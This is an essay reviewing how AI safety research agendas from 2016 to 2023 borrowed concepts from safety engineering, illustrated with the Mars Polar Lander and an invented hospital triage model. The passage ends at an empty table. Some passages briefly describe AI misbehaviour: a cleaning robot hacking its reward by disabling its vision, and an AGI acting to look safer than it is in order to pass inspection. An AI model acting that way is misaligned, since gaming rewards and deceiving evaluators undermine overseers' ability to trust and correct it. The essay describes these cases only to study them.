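# Safety engineering concepts in AI safety writing before frontier safety frameworks, 2016–2023

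## Safety engineering and AI safety writing as they stood in 2016

Safety engineering is the discipline of preventing accidents in hazardous technology. Its practitioners work out how a system such as an aircraft, a reactor or a radiotherapy machine could cause harm, change the design or operating rules to reduce the risk, and argue to a regulator or customer that the remaining danger is acceptable. The formal discipline mostly dates from the years after the Second World War. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) traces it to several parallel efforts in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission had to defend nuclear power in public debate, civil aviation had to convince a sceptical public to fly, the chemical industry was running larger plants with more lethal substances, and the Department of Defense was developing ballistic missiles. These efforts produced quite different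 approaches, and basic terms still vary between industries.

AI safety is a younger field than safety engineering. Its writers ask how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through defects, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Between 2016 and 2023, many of them adopted safety engineering terms such as hazard, defence in depth and safety case. It is less clear how much of the engineering itself they adopted, and answering that requires some definitions.

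### Loss, hazard and risk

Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT, defines an accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as death, injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. Her definitions are widely used. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) extends losses to anything stakeholders value, including reputation and sensitive information. The planners of one mission to an icy moon, for example, counted it as a loss if a later expedition mistook organisms from Earth for native life. Stakeholders have to agree on the losses before any analysis begins. Machine learning papers often use "accident" more narrowly, for harmful behaviour that results from poor design, so "loss" is the less ambiguous word.

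A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Leveson writes the relation as a simple sum:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

A release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. The definition therefore focuses on the part of the accident that designers can do something about. It also excludes states that the system needs to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not the hazard, because an air traffic control system has to allow it. The hazard is two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation.

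Risk combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards and their causes before a loss happens. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, describe it as identifying the hazards, estimating how critical each one is, and examining the design for what could cause them. Engineers then write safety requirements to deal with those causes. Standard procedures include fault trees and failure mode tables. Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of the most critical safety decisions are made during early concept development, before many teams have started their hazard analysis.

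### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. A system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft launched in January 1999, is a good example.

The cause of the Mars Polar Lander's destruction is not known for certain, but Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) describes the most likely scenario. Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The flight software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of that signal, because a lander still under thrust could overturn. The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well before landing. Engineers knew about this, but the software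 requirements did not mention it, so the software's designers did not allow for it. In this scenario, the software began using the sensor data at a height of 40 metres, treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander then fell and hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

On this account, no component failed. The sensors behaved as they normally did, and the software met its written requirements. Better sensors of the same kind, or a second copy of the software, would not have prevented the crash.

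If a fault had made the lander's software drop the shutdown command at 40 metres, the software would have been unreliable but safe, since it would have failed to meet its requirements while the engines kept running as they should. The same fault at touchdown could have tipped the lander over. Whether a component's behaviour is safe depends on what the rest of the system is doing at the time. Leveson illustrates this with human operators, who sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that does not fit the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators contributed to an accident by following their training.

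Sometimes improving one of the two properties worsens the other. A stronger pressure tank will burst less often, but at a higher pressure, so the rupture may do more damage.

### An invented example: ranking patients for urgent care

Most of the cases above involve machinery. An invented case will help apply the same ideas to machine learning, and several later calculations depend on it.

A hospital uses a model to rank 1,000 patients a day for urgent care, and 20 of them need it. The model misses 5 per cent of those 20, or one a day on average. A nurse reviews the ranking and catches 80 per cent of the model's misses. That leaves an average of one missed patient every five days, or 73 a year.

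The loss here is an urgent patient who dies or suffers lasting injury because care came too late. The hazard is an urgent patient waiting in the ordinary queue without anyone knowing. Not all of the 73 will come to harm, since some illnesses worsen slowly and some patients will get attention by complaining. The speed of the illness and whether the patient complains are environmental conditions, and a risk estimate would need figures for them too.

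The usual measures of model quality capture little of this. If 20 of 1,000 patients were urgent, a model that marked nobody as urgent would be 98 per cent accurate but would miss all 20.

The example also assumes that someone knows which 20 patients are truly urgent, and in practice that assumption can fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model, examined by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used patients' past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients there spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. A model like that could predict cost very reliably and still put the wrong people at the back of the queue,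 much as the lander's software correctly carried out an incomplete requirement.

### Four groups of writers

Writers on AI safety in these years fell roughly into four groups, which did not read each other's work much.

Machine learning safety researchers built and tested learning systems, and published their work as preprints and at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Writers on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, focused mainly on AI more capable than people. They published in philosophy journals, in books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and in the reports and blogs of small institutes. The fairness and accountability community studied discrimination and other harms from systems already in use, and from 2018 it had its own annual conference, now called FAccT. Assurance engineers, who establish that safety-critical systems are fit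 for use, wrote for technical standards and for engineering venues such as the SafeComp conference.

The communities overlapped, particularly those working on machine learning and existential risk. In January 2015 many people from both signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter's list of prominent signatories includes the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, as well as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The list identifies nobody as a safety engineer. *AI Magazine* brought the letter to the AI profession that December, printing it under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

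The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge described the letter in a notice titled *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The notice distinguishes "AI scientists" from "AI safety researchers", and lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, in the second group. So in early 2015 a reader could still take "AI safety researcher" to mean someone who wrote about superintelligence.

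### The name before the methods

Existential risk writers were the first to put "safety engineering" and AI together in a title. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a conference paper on "artificial intelligence safety engineering" in October 2011. Yampolskiy and Fox expanded it into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which appeared in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI at or above the human level in all areas.

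Yampolskiy and Fox argued against machine ethics, a literature on which moral theory to build into machines, and proposed a new field called "AI Safety Engineering" in its place. Their main ambition, drawn from mathematics, was that an AI that rewrites itself should be able to prove, at each generation, that the next version is safe. They admitted that this might be impossible, because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. They borrowed the idea of confinement from computer security, which means running an AI in a sealed environment and restricting what it can send out. One version allows only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two promising cancer treatments, each needing three years of work, might ask the AI which to try first. The answer fits in a single bit, and a wrong answer delays the cure by three years but does not lose it. They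 also proposed review boards, modeled on those in medicine and biology, that could restrict or ban dangerous research.

This is a reasonable list of precautions, and the safe question in particular is a neat way to limit what a bad output can do. But the paper contains no hazard analysis, and its references include nothing on that subject, accident causation or safety cases. This may be partly because Yampolskiy and Fox held that "simple constraints on behavior have no value" against an AI clever enough to get around them. Traditional safety engineering consists largely of imposing constraints on machines that do not look for ways to evade them. However, Yampolskiy and Fox did not mention the traditional methods, even to reject them.

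MIRI (2014) came somewhat closer. Its post on groundwork for AGI safety engineering quoted engineers of Air Force flight systems on why testing autonomous machines in every state was becoming impossible, in a passage that used the phrase "hazard analysis". It also cited John Rushby's paper on safety cases from the 2013 SafeComp conference, so at least one existential risk writer had been reading work by assurance engineers. The post described a hazard particular to AGI, in which a program expects to serve its goals better by passing a safety inspection and so acts to look safer than it is. But MIRI did not carry out a hazard analysis or write a safety case, and turned instead to mathematical models of ideal agents, arguing that this area was less crowded and that the theory had to come first.

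*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which accompanied the 2015 letter, took more from engineering than either of these. It divided the technical work into verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against manipulation, and control, meaning people's ability to correct the system once it is running. It drew on control theory, studies of how people share tasks with automated systems, and formal methods. Its examples of formal methods in use were an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness and a military programme for high-assurance software.

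Their account of validity closely resembles the lesson of the Mars lander. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ was the wrong requirement. In their example of a wrong ψ, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again. They noted that nobody can prove that a specification is the right one.

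When no proof is available, engineers use hazard analysis to find missing or mistaken requirements by working back from the losses. Yet none of the document's 95 references deals with hazard analysis or accident causation.

Kroll and colleagues complain that AI safety writers treat AI as a "completely novel or alien technology" for which safety has to be reinvented. This criticism is fair to Yampolskiy and Fox but fits Russell, Dewey and Tegmark less well, since they borrowed freely from established engineering and left out only the branch that studies accidents. Yampolskiy was still not drawing on that branch at the end of 2016. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) collected reported AI failures and recommended ideas from cybersecurity experts.

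### Three levels of uptake, and why the period ends in 2023

A concept can enter AI safety writing in three ways. A writer *mentions* it by using the term, *explains* it by setting out how it works, possibly with a made-up example, and *applies* it by carrying out the procedure on a real system and reporting the findings. By these definitions, MIRI mentioned hazard analysis and safety cases in 2014. The line between explaining and applying can blur. Diemert and Weber, for example, carried out a full hazard analysis on three software systems that change their own behaviour, but they took the systems from descriptions in the research literature.

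The period ends in September 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. In such a framework, a developer names a level of capability that would be dangerous, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon, and tests whether its models have reached it. The developer publicly commits not to release a model that reaches that level, or in some cases not to continue training it, until specified protections are in place. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

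Before frontier safety frameworks, ideas from safety engineering reached AI developers mostly as advice. Writers could recommend safety cases, but until September 2023 no company had published a commitment for a safety case to support. If the lack of such a commitment was what kept developers from applying these methods, applications should have become more common after that date.

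## What the machine learning safety agendas took from safety engineering

A research agenda is a paper that lists open problems and invites other researchers to work on them. Machine learning researchers published several on safety from 2016 onwards. These agendas are a good place to look for ideas from safety engineering, because their writers had to explain what an accident is and point newcomers to earlier work. Reference lists are imperfect evidence, since people can know a field without citing it, but a student who learned the subject from these papers would have met only the fields they cite.

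### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published one of the first machine learning safety agendas in June 2016. Olah (2016) announced it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that the field needed practical approaches for "engineering AI systems that operate safely and reliably".

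*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design of an AI system. This is narrower than a loss. Suppose a patient in the hospital example dies because the nurse who checks the model's ranking had left to help on another ward. The death is a loss, but it is an accident in the machine learning sense only if the lack of cover counts as a flaw in the AI system's design.

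"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by where the machine learning process went wrong and illustrates each kind with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a numerical reward.

Sometimes the designer rewards the wrong thing. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase to clean faster, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking.

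In other cases the designer knows what the robot should do but can't practically check its work often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside lost phones, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object it finds. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of scalable oversight.

Even with the right objective, a cleaning robot can cause harm as it learns. It has to experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in one place may also be harmful in another. For example, it might try to wash an office pet with soap if it has never encountered one before (robustness to distributional shift).

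"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews existing work on each problem and suggests experiments. To limit side effects, for example, a designer could penalise a robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty measures how much the surroundings differ from their starting state, but it would also lead the robot to try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better penalty compares the surroundings with how they would look had the robot stood still, though stopping suddenly is not harmless if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The paper proposes starting with a toy world in which an agent moves a block past a set of vases, with a new random layout each time so that it can't memorise the route.

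A hazard analysis of the same robot would work in the opposite direction. An engineer would first ask the people in the office which losses matter to them, such as an electrocution or the destruction of confidential papers. They would then look for states of the robot and the office that could lead to those losses, and write requirements to prevent them. The result might be a rule that the robot never carries water near a socket, which would be useful for this robot but perhaps not for any other.

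Amodei and colleagues wanted results that would carry over between systems. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a method that works for one might work for the other. But they wrote that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing, or careful thought by designers about "the individual failure modes of each deployed system". That is close to a description of hazard analysis, but they did not explain how designers should do it or cite anyone who does.

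### Proofs about aircraft, but nothing on accidents

*Concrete Problems* has 170 references. None of them concerns hazard analysis, accident causation or safety cases.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws on several other fields in its discussion of distributional shift alone. From econometrics it takes work on instrumental variables, including papers from the 1950s, and from control theory it takes ways of keeping a system within reach of a safe state. From software engineering it takes the idea that a component should come with a contract stating what it will do and under what conditions. It describes the usual contract in machine learning as very brittle, because the system is only expected to perform well if the world looks exactly like the training data.

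"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also arrived at some engineering ideas independently. For example, it suggests preventing reward hacking by combining several reward functions, which could be separate physical implementations of one function or different approximations to the same goal. It warns that some bad behaviours might affect all of the reward functions "in a correlated manner", a problem safety engineers call common-cause failure.

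Amodei and colleagues' nearest references to safety engineering are three papers listed under "Cyber-Physical Systems Community", meaning researchers who study computer systems that interact with the physical world. Two papers cover aircraft control and collision avoidance, and one covers motorway traffic. All three use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every situation the proof covers. Amodei and colleagues call the aircraft work "impressive and successful", but set it aside because it had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

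In 2016 it was reasonable to doubt that formal proof would work for machine learning systems. Engineers can write down the equations that govern two aircraft on a collision course, but nobody can define what counts as a vase in a camera image that precisely, so it is hard even to state what a proof about a robot's vision should prove. This difficulty applies only to proof, and an engineer can work out that a wet mop near a socket is dangerous without proving anything about a neural network. Amodei and colleagues gave no reason in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for leaving out hazard analysis, and they may not have thought of it as a neighbouring field. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later objected that the paper also neglected the people and institutions around an AI system.

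### Agendas that cited one another

A month later, MIRI published its own machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The post announcing it, *New paper* (2016), explained how its problems related to those of *Concrete Problems*. The agenda surveys eight research topics and sets a very demanding standard for them, with guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", which it calls indispensable in safety-critical systems.

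Taylor and colleagues use the engineering term "safety-critical", but their precedent for such a guarantee comes from machine learning, in a framework called "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK). They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognise brightness. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits its data and answers only when they all agree. Given a picture of an American tank in sunshine, the hypotheses about tank type and brightness would give different answers, so the learner would ask a person. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct.

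By contrast, engineers of safety-critical systems usually work out which mistakes could lead to a loss, then add protections until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the hospital example, it hardly matters if the model puts two patients with minor complaints in the wrong order, and a nurse can catch some of the mistakes that do matter. Taylor and colleagues have a related idea they call error tolerance, which means that a system should avoid doing great harm even when its objective is slightly wrong. But they look for this tolerance mainly in the design of the agent's goals and learning, whereas an engineer would also look at the equipment and people around the agent.

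Their alphabetical reference list has 76 entries from Abbeel to Pulina, and none is about hazard analysis, accidents or safety cases. Leveson's work would appear among them if it were cited. The last, a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, describes a way to verify a simplified version of a neural network against safety constraints, so a few researchers had been trying to verify neural networks since at least that year.

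Later agendas built on these. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes training an agent on a reward function learned from its user's feedback. The introduction credits eight earlier works for their taxonomies and definitions of the problem. All eight come from AI safety itself, including *Concrete Problems*, the MIRI agenda and the 2015 research priorities document.

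Also in 2018, DeepMind researchers divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) used the same three categories to explain the field to policymakers, and defined AI safety as "an area of machine learning research". Under that definition, a study of how a hospital uses its triage model is not AI safety work unless it is also machine learning research.

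80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, compared AI safety to bridge engineering in its introduction to an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. It observed that nobody leaves a bridge's safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers", because safety is central to the whole design. This is a sensible point about who should be responsible, but it doesn't depend on any specific bridge engineering practice.

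### Four references in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety"

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021, revised 2022), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues set out to revise and expand *Concrete Problems* five years on. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had worked on the earlier paper. Four of the agenda's 210 references are works of safety engineering.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two of the four, Frola and Miller's 1984 report *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, for the estimate that most critical safety decisions come early in development, and give the figure as about 75 per cent. They conclude that safety research should start now. This stretches the evidence somewhat, because the estimate is about the design of a single system, such as an aircraft, and they apply it to a whole field of research. Their own example of the Internet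 fits better, since its designers built it for academic use without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully made up for that. They cite Leveson only for the number, and do not mention her accident model, STAMP, or STPA, the procedure that goes with it.

Hendrycks and colleagues make more substantial use of a chapter from *Managing the Unexpected*, a book on high reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations, such as aircraft carriers, with few serious accidents. They suggest that such organisations may one day operate powerful AI systems, and they derive a technical requirement from this idea. Operators would need software that detects nearly all real anomalies and raises few false alarms, since operators who hear too many will stop paying attention. The software should also help to explain how each anomaly arose.

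The fourth is a handbook on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it to give an example of a hardware method that did not carry over to software.

The counts in the table below include references mainly about the methods or theory of safety engineering, meaning hazard analysis, accident causation, safety cases or the safe running of hazardous organisations. They exclude work on formal verification, reports on particular accidents and papers mainly about AI.

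| Agenda | References counted | Safety engineering | Nearest of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 170 | 0 | Three papers on formal verification of aircraft and road traffic control |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | 76 (Abbeel to Pulina) | 0 | One paper on verifying neural networks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022 revision | 210 | 4 | Three documents cited on the Boeing 737 MAX, a US defence review, and a paper on AI and robust organisations |

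A looser rule would raise the last count to about nine, which is still only 4 per cent of the list.

The appendix to *Unsolved Problems* borrows more of safety engineering's vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues define a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, and distinguish it from risk, which also depends on exposure. A wet floor is a hazard, but people who heed the warning sign face less risk. They list five "abstract hazards": known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails (rare and extreme events), and adversaries and deception. In a table showing which research problems help with each hazard, they mark anomaly detection as helping with all five.

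These are not hazards in Leveson's sense, because they are not states of a particular system that its designers can prevent. A hospital cannot require that there be no long tails, but it can require that a nurse see any patient whose records look unlike the model's training data. Someone has to study the hospital to write that requirement, and the five categories might be useful prompts for such a study.

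The appendix also ranks the research problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. This ranking is for choosing what to research, whereas an engineer would rank hazards by the likelihood and severity of the resulting losses. Hendrycks and colleagues say they focused on machine learning experiments because they expected most of their readers to be machine learning researchers, which probably explains much of this difference. On the three levels of uptake, they mention FMEA, explain hazards and risk, and apply none of the procedures to a real system. They also drew their four research areas as layers of Swiss cheese. Hendrycks returned to the engineering literature at more length in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022).

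### Would the older methods have worked?

Of these writers, only Hendrycks and colleagues argue directly that established safety methods are not enough. They point out that programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, while a machine learning system runs on learned numerical weights that nobody can easily read. Testing the system on particular cases gives developers little information about how it will behave in others. It has no separate modules, so errors are hard to trace and can't be fixed with a short patch. It may also develop abilities that its designers did not plan. They also argue that, since methods designed for electromechanical hardware did not generalise to the new problems of software, "we should expect software safety methodologies not to generalize" to machine learning.

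The agendas claim that developers cannot rely exclusively on older practices, which few engineers would dispute. They also make the much stronger claim that the older methods will not generalise, which could give researchers a reason not to learn them.

The history supports the weaker claim better. Methods that look for broken parts worked badly for software. In the most likely account of the Mars Polar Lander's loss, for example, no part broke. But safety engineers responded by developing new methods for systems with a lot of software. One of these, STPA, appears in the book by Leveson that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, and Diemert and Weber later used it to analyse software that changes its own behaviour. If machine learning requires another such revision, the people doing it will need to know the existing methods well.

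Some ideas from software engineering also carried over. DeepMind (2019) started from the programmer's definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, and looked for ways to check learned models against a list of desirable properties, such as giving stable answers when the input changes slightly or obeying constraints that prevent catastrophic failures. This approach keeps the idea of a specification but abandons checking by reading the code. It also keeps a weakness of specifications, since a model can meet every item on a list that omits something important.

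Interest in proving that systems are safe has also returned. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to give quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems by combining a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that checks the system against them. The proposal is a research programme, and the paper describes technical challenges for all three components. But it presents the approach as promising and underexplored, whereas *Concrete Problems* had set it aside as often infeasible.

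The properties that Hendrycks and colleagues list hinder some methods more than others. Reading code line by line, or listing how each module can fail, is very difficult without readable code or modules. These properties interfere much less with working back from a loss. In the hospital example, an engineer does not need to look inside the model to identify the hazard, an urgent patient in the wrong queue, or safeguards such as a nurse's review or a limit on how long anyone waits unseen.

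The numbers are less reliable. Suppose a new virus produces symptoms that were rare in the training data, and the model's miss rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. It now misses 3 of the day's 20 urgent patients. If the nurse still catches 80 per cent of the misses, 0.6 patients a day go undetected, or 219 a year, compared with the original estimate of 73. The analysis identified the right hazard and safeguards, but its estimate of undetected patients was too low by a factor of three. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that testing on particular cases is a weak basis for claims about safety, although this is a problem for the estimate more than for the method.

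Their argument is strongest for general-purpose models. A triage model only ranks patients, so an engineer can list the ways a ranking could cause harm. GPT-3 models became able to do arithmetic as they grew larger, although nobody had explicitly trained them to. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a model whose users found after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the images they could make with it. If developers do not know what a model can do, they cannot list all the ways it might cause harm, and their hazard analysis will have gaps.

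Developers later returned to older methods despite that difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind agenda for systems far more general than GPT-3, outlines how its techniques could be combined to produce safety cases.

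## Safe design principles: margins, safe failure and procedural safeguards

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney looked for a machine learning counterpart to each of four general strategies from safety engineering. Varshney presented the paper in January, five months before *Concrete Problems* appeared.

The four strategies come from Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, who collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups:

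- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of containing it. An airship without hydrogen needs no equipment to stop the hydrogen igniting.
- **Safety reserves** make a structure stronger than it should need to be. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the heaviest load that its designers expect. A reserve can also be a difference, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, and engineers then call it a safety margin.
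- **Safe fail** means that a system does no harm when it stops working properly. A dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep.
- **Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core design, such as audits, posted warnings and training. Evacuation drills on a ship are an example.

The fourth principle in an earlier list, from *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), was multiple independent barriers, a form of defence in depth. Neither the 2008 grouping nor Varshney gave barriers their own heading.

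### Why a low average error is not enough

Hansson, a philosopher of technology in Stockholm, imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that the ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. People also believed the Titanic was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

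Decision theorists speak of risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and of uncertainty when they don't. Varshney includes both in defining safety as "the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". An event is harmful only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so minor annoyances are not safety problems. Risk is the expected severity of harm. The uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain.

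Standard machine learning addresses only the risk. Training looks for the model *h* with the lowest average error on *m* past examples:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information about case *i*, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is a penalty for the gap between that answer and the model's prediction. If the examples come from the same distribution as future cases, this average approaches the true average as *m* grows.

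Varshney gives several reasons why a low average penalty is not enough for safety. Future cases may come from a different distribution, as when a new virus reaches the hospital in the earlier example. Even when the distribution stays the same, some kinds of case may be too rare to appear in the training data, and the model's predictions for them depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning method. The penalty L also usually measures prediction error rather than human harm, so a missed stroke could count the same as a missed kidney infection.

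Results in a small sample can also be much worse than the average. The hospital's model misses one urgent patient a day on average, but if the misses are independent, it will miss three or more on about one day in 13.

Varshney thought these problems mattered much more in some applications than in others. Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, support decisions that profoundly affect people's lives. They also tend to involve fewer predictions and more doubt about whether the training data is representative. In Type B applications, such as choosing how far to compress a video stream or which news story to put at the top of a web page, mistakes do little harm and developers may have billions of examples. Varshney concluded that developers of Type B applications could concentrate on average error.

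The distinction works for a model with a single use, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which may suggest a film to one user and advise another about chest pain. Even a speech recogniser, which Varshney puts in Type B, would belong in Type A if a hospital used it to record drug doses.

### The four strategies in machine learning

For inherently safe design, Varshney recommends using models that people can interpret and removing features that do not cause the outcome. Suppose the hospital's model has learned to rank patients from one clinic lower because that clinic happened to send few urgent cases during data collection. Someone reading such a model could notice this and delete the feature. Varshney accepts that the model may then score worse on data like its training data, in return for less uncertainty on other data.

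Deleting the feature resembles taking the hydrogen out of an airship. Interpretability fits the comparison less well, since it only helps people find the hazard. It would not by itself have corrected the real model that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, because the developers had trained it to predict the wrong thing.

The counterpart of a safety reserve is a model that holds up reasonably well whichever distribution turns out to be the true one. Varshney uses θ for the unknown, and has the designer constrain or minimise one of two quantities:

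max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)  or  max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

R(h, θ) is the risk of model h if θ is the truth, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model designers could have built had they known θ. The ratio of R(h, θ) to R*(θ) corresponds to a safety factor, and the difference between them corresponds to a safety margin.

In the hospital example, θ could be either ordinary conditions or an outbreak of the new virus. The invented figures below measure risk as the share of urgent patients missed.

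| | Ordinary conditions | New virus | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible if θ were known | 4% | 6% | – | – |
| Current model | 5% | 15% | 2.5 | 9 points |
| Alternative model | 7% | 9% | 1.75 | 3 points |

Training on ordinary data alone favours the current model, while both of Varshney's measures favour the alternative. With this reserve, the hospital's model would miss 1.4 patients on an ordinary day instead of 1, before the nurse's review, but 1.8 a day during an outbreak instead of 3.

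This reserve covers less than a bridge's safety factor does. Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Varshney's formula covers variations that a designer can write down as values of θ. These most resemble the variations in loads and materials. The formula doesn't protect against values of θ that nobody thought to include.

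Varshney also describes a safety factor for fairness, which divides the risk of harm in a protected group by the risk in everyone else and sets a minimum for the result, such as 4/5. A minimum would not stop the protected group from suffering far more harm, even though the stated aim is to keep its risk from being much higher. Varshney may have had in mind a ratio of good outcomes, such as approved loans, for which a minimum would make sense.

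For safe failure, Varshney proposes the reject option, in which a model makes no prediction when it is not confident and a person examines the case instead. The model usually rejects cases close to the decision boundary, which separates the cases it would label one way from those it would label the other. This works where training examples are plentiful, but where there are few or none, the boundary's position is largely guesswork, and the model can lack a good basis for its answer even in cases far from the boundary. Varshney therefore recommends always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

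The reject option also needs more things to work than a dead man's handle does. Leveson's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards, which maintain safety by their presence and fail into safe states, from active ones, which require something to detect the danger and correct it. Detection and recovery are less reliable than the physical principles behind passive safeguards. The reject option is an active safeguard that needs both software to detect the doubtful case and a person who is free to look at it.

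The procedural safeguards are user experience design and openness. Non-specialists often run Type A systems, and well-designed software can warn them about mistakes in choosing training data or setting up an evaluation. Publishing the code lets outsiders audit it, but a model's behaviour also depends on its data, so Varshney recommends open data too. This is more practical for government statistics than for patient records, which a hospital can't simply publish. Varshney says less about the routine work of running a system safely, such as maintenance and incident reporting, which Hansson counts among the generally important safety practices.

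### A deferral band for the hospital

In the hospital example, suppose the model gives each of the 1,000 daily patients a score between 0 and 1 and classifies anyone above 0.5 as urgent. The hospital then adds a reject option in the form of a deferral band: a nurse examines every patient who scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

The calculation uses the following assumptions. The model misses one urgent patient a day, and 60 per cent of these patients fall in the band, which contains 40 patients a day. Examinations take six minutes each and identify 95 per cent of the urgent patients examined. Patients below the band still get only the nurse's ordinary review, which catches 80 per cent of the model's misses, and the extra work does not make that review less careful.

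With the band, 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.11 urgent patients a day go undetected, or about 40 a year instead of 73. The band avoids about 33 misses a year. It takes four nurse hours a day, or about 44 hours for each miss avoided.

A wider band gives poorer returns. Suppose that lowering its bottom edge to 0.1 brings in 150 patients and 0.8 of the daily miss.

| Deferral band | Patients examined per day | Extra nurse hours per day | Undetected urgent patients per year |
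|---|---|---|---|
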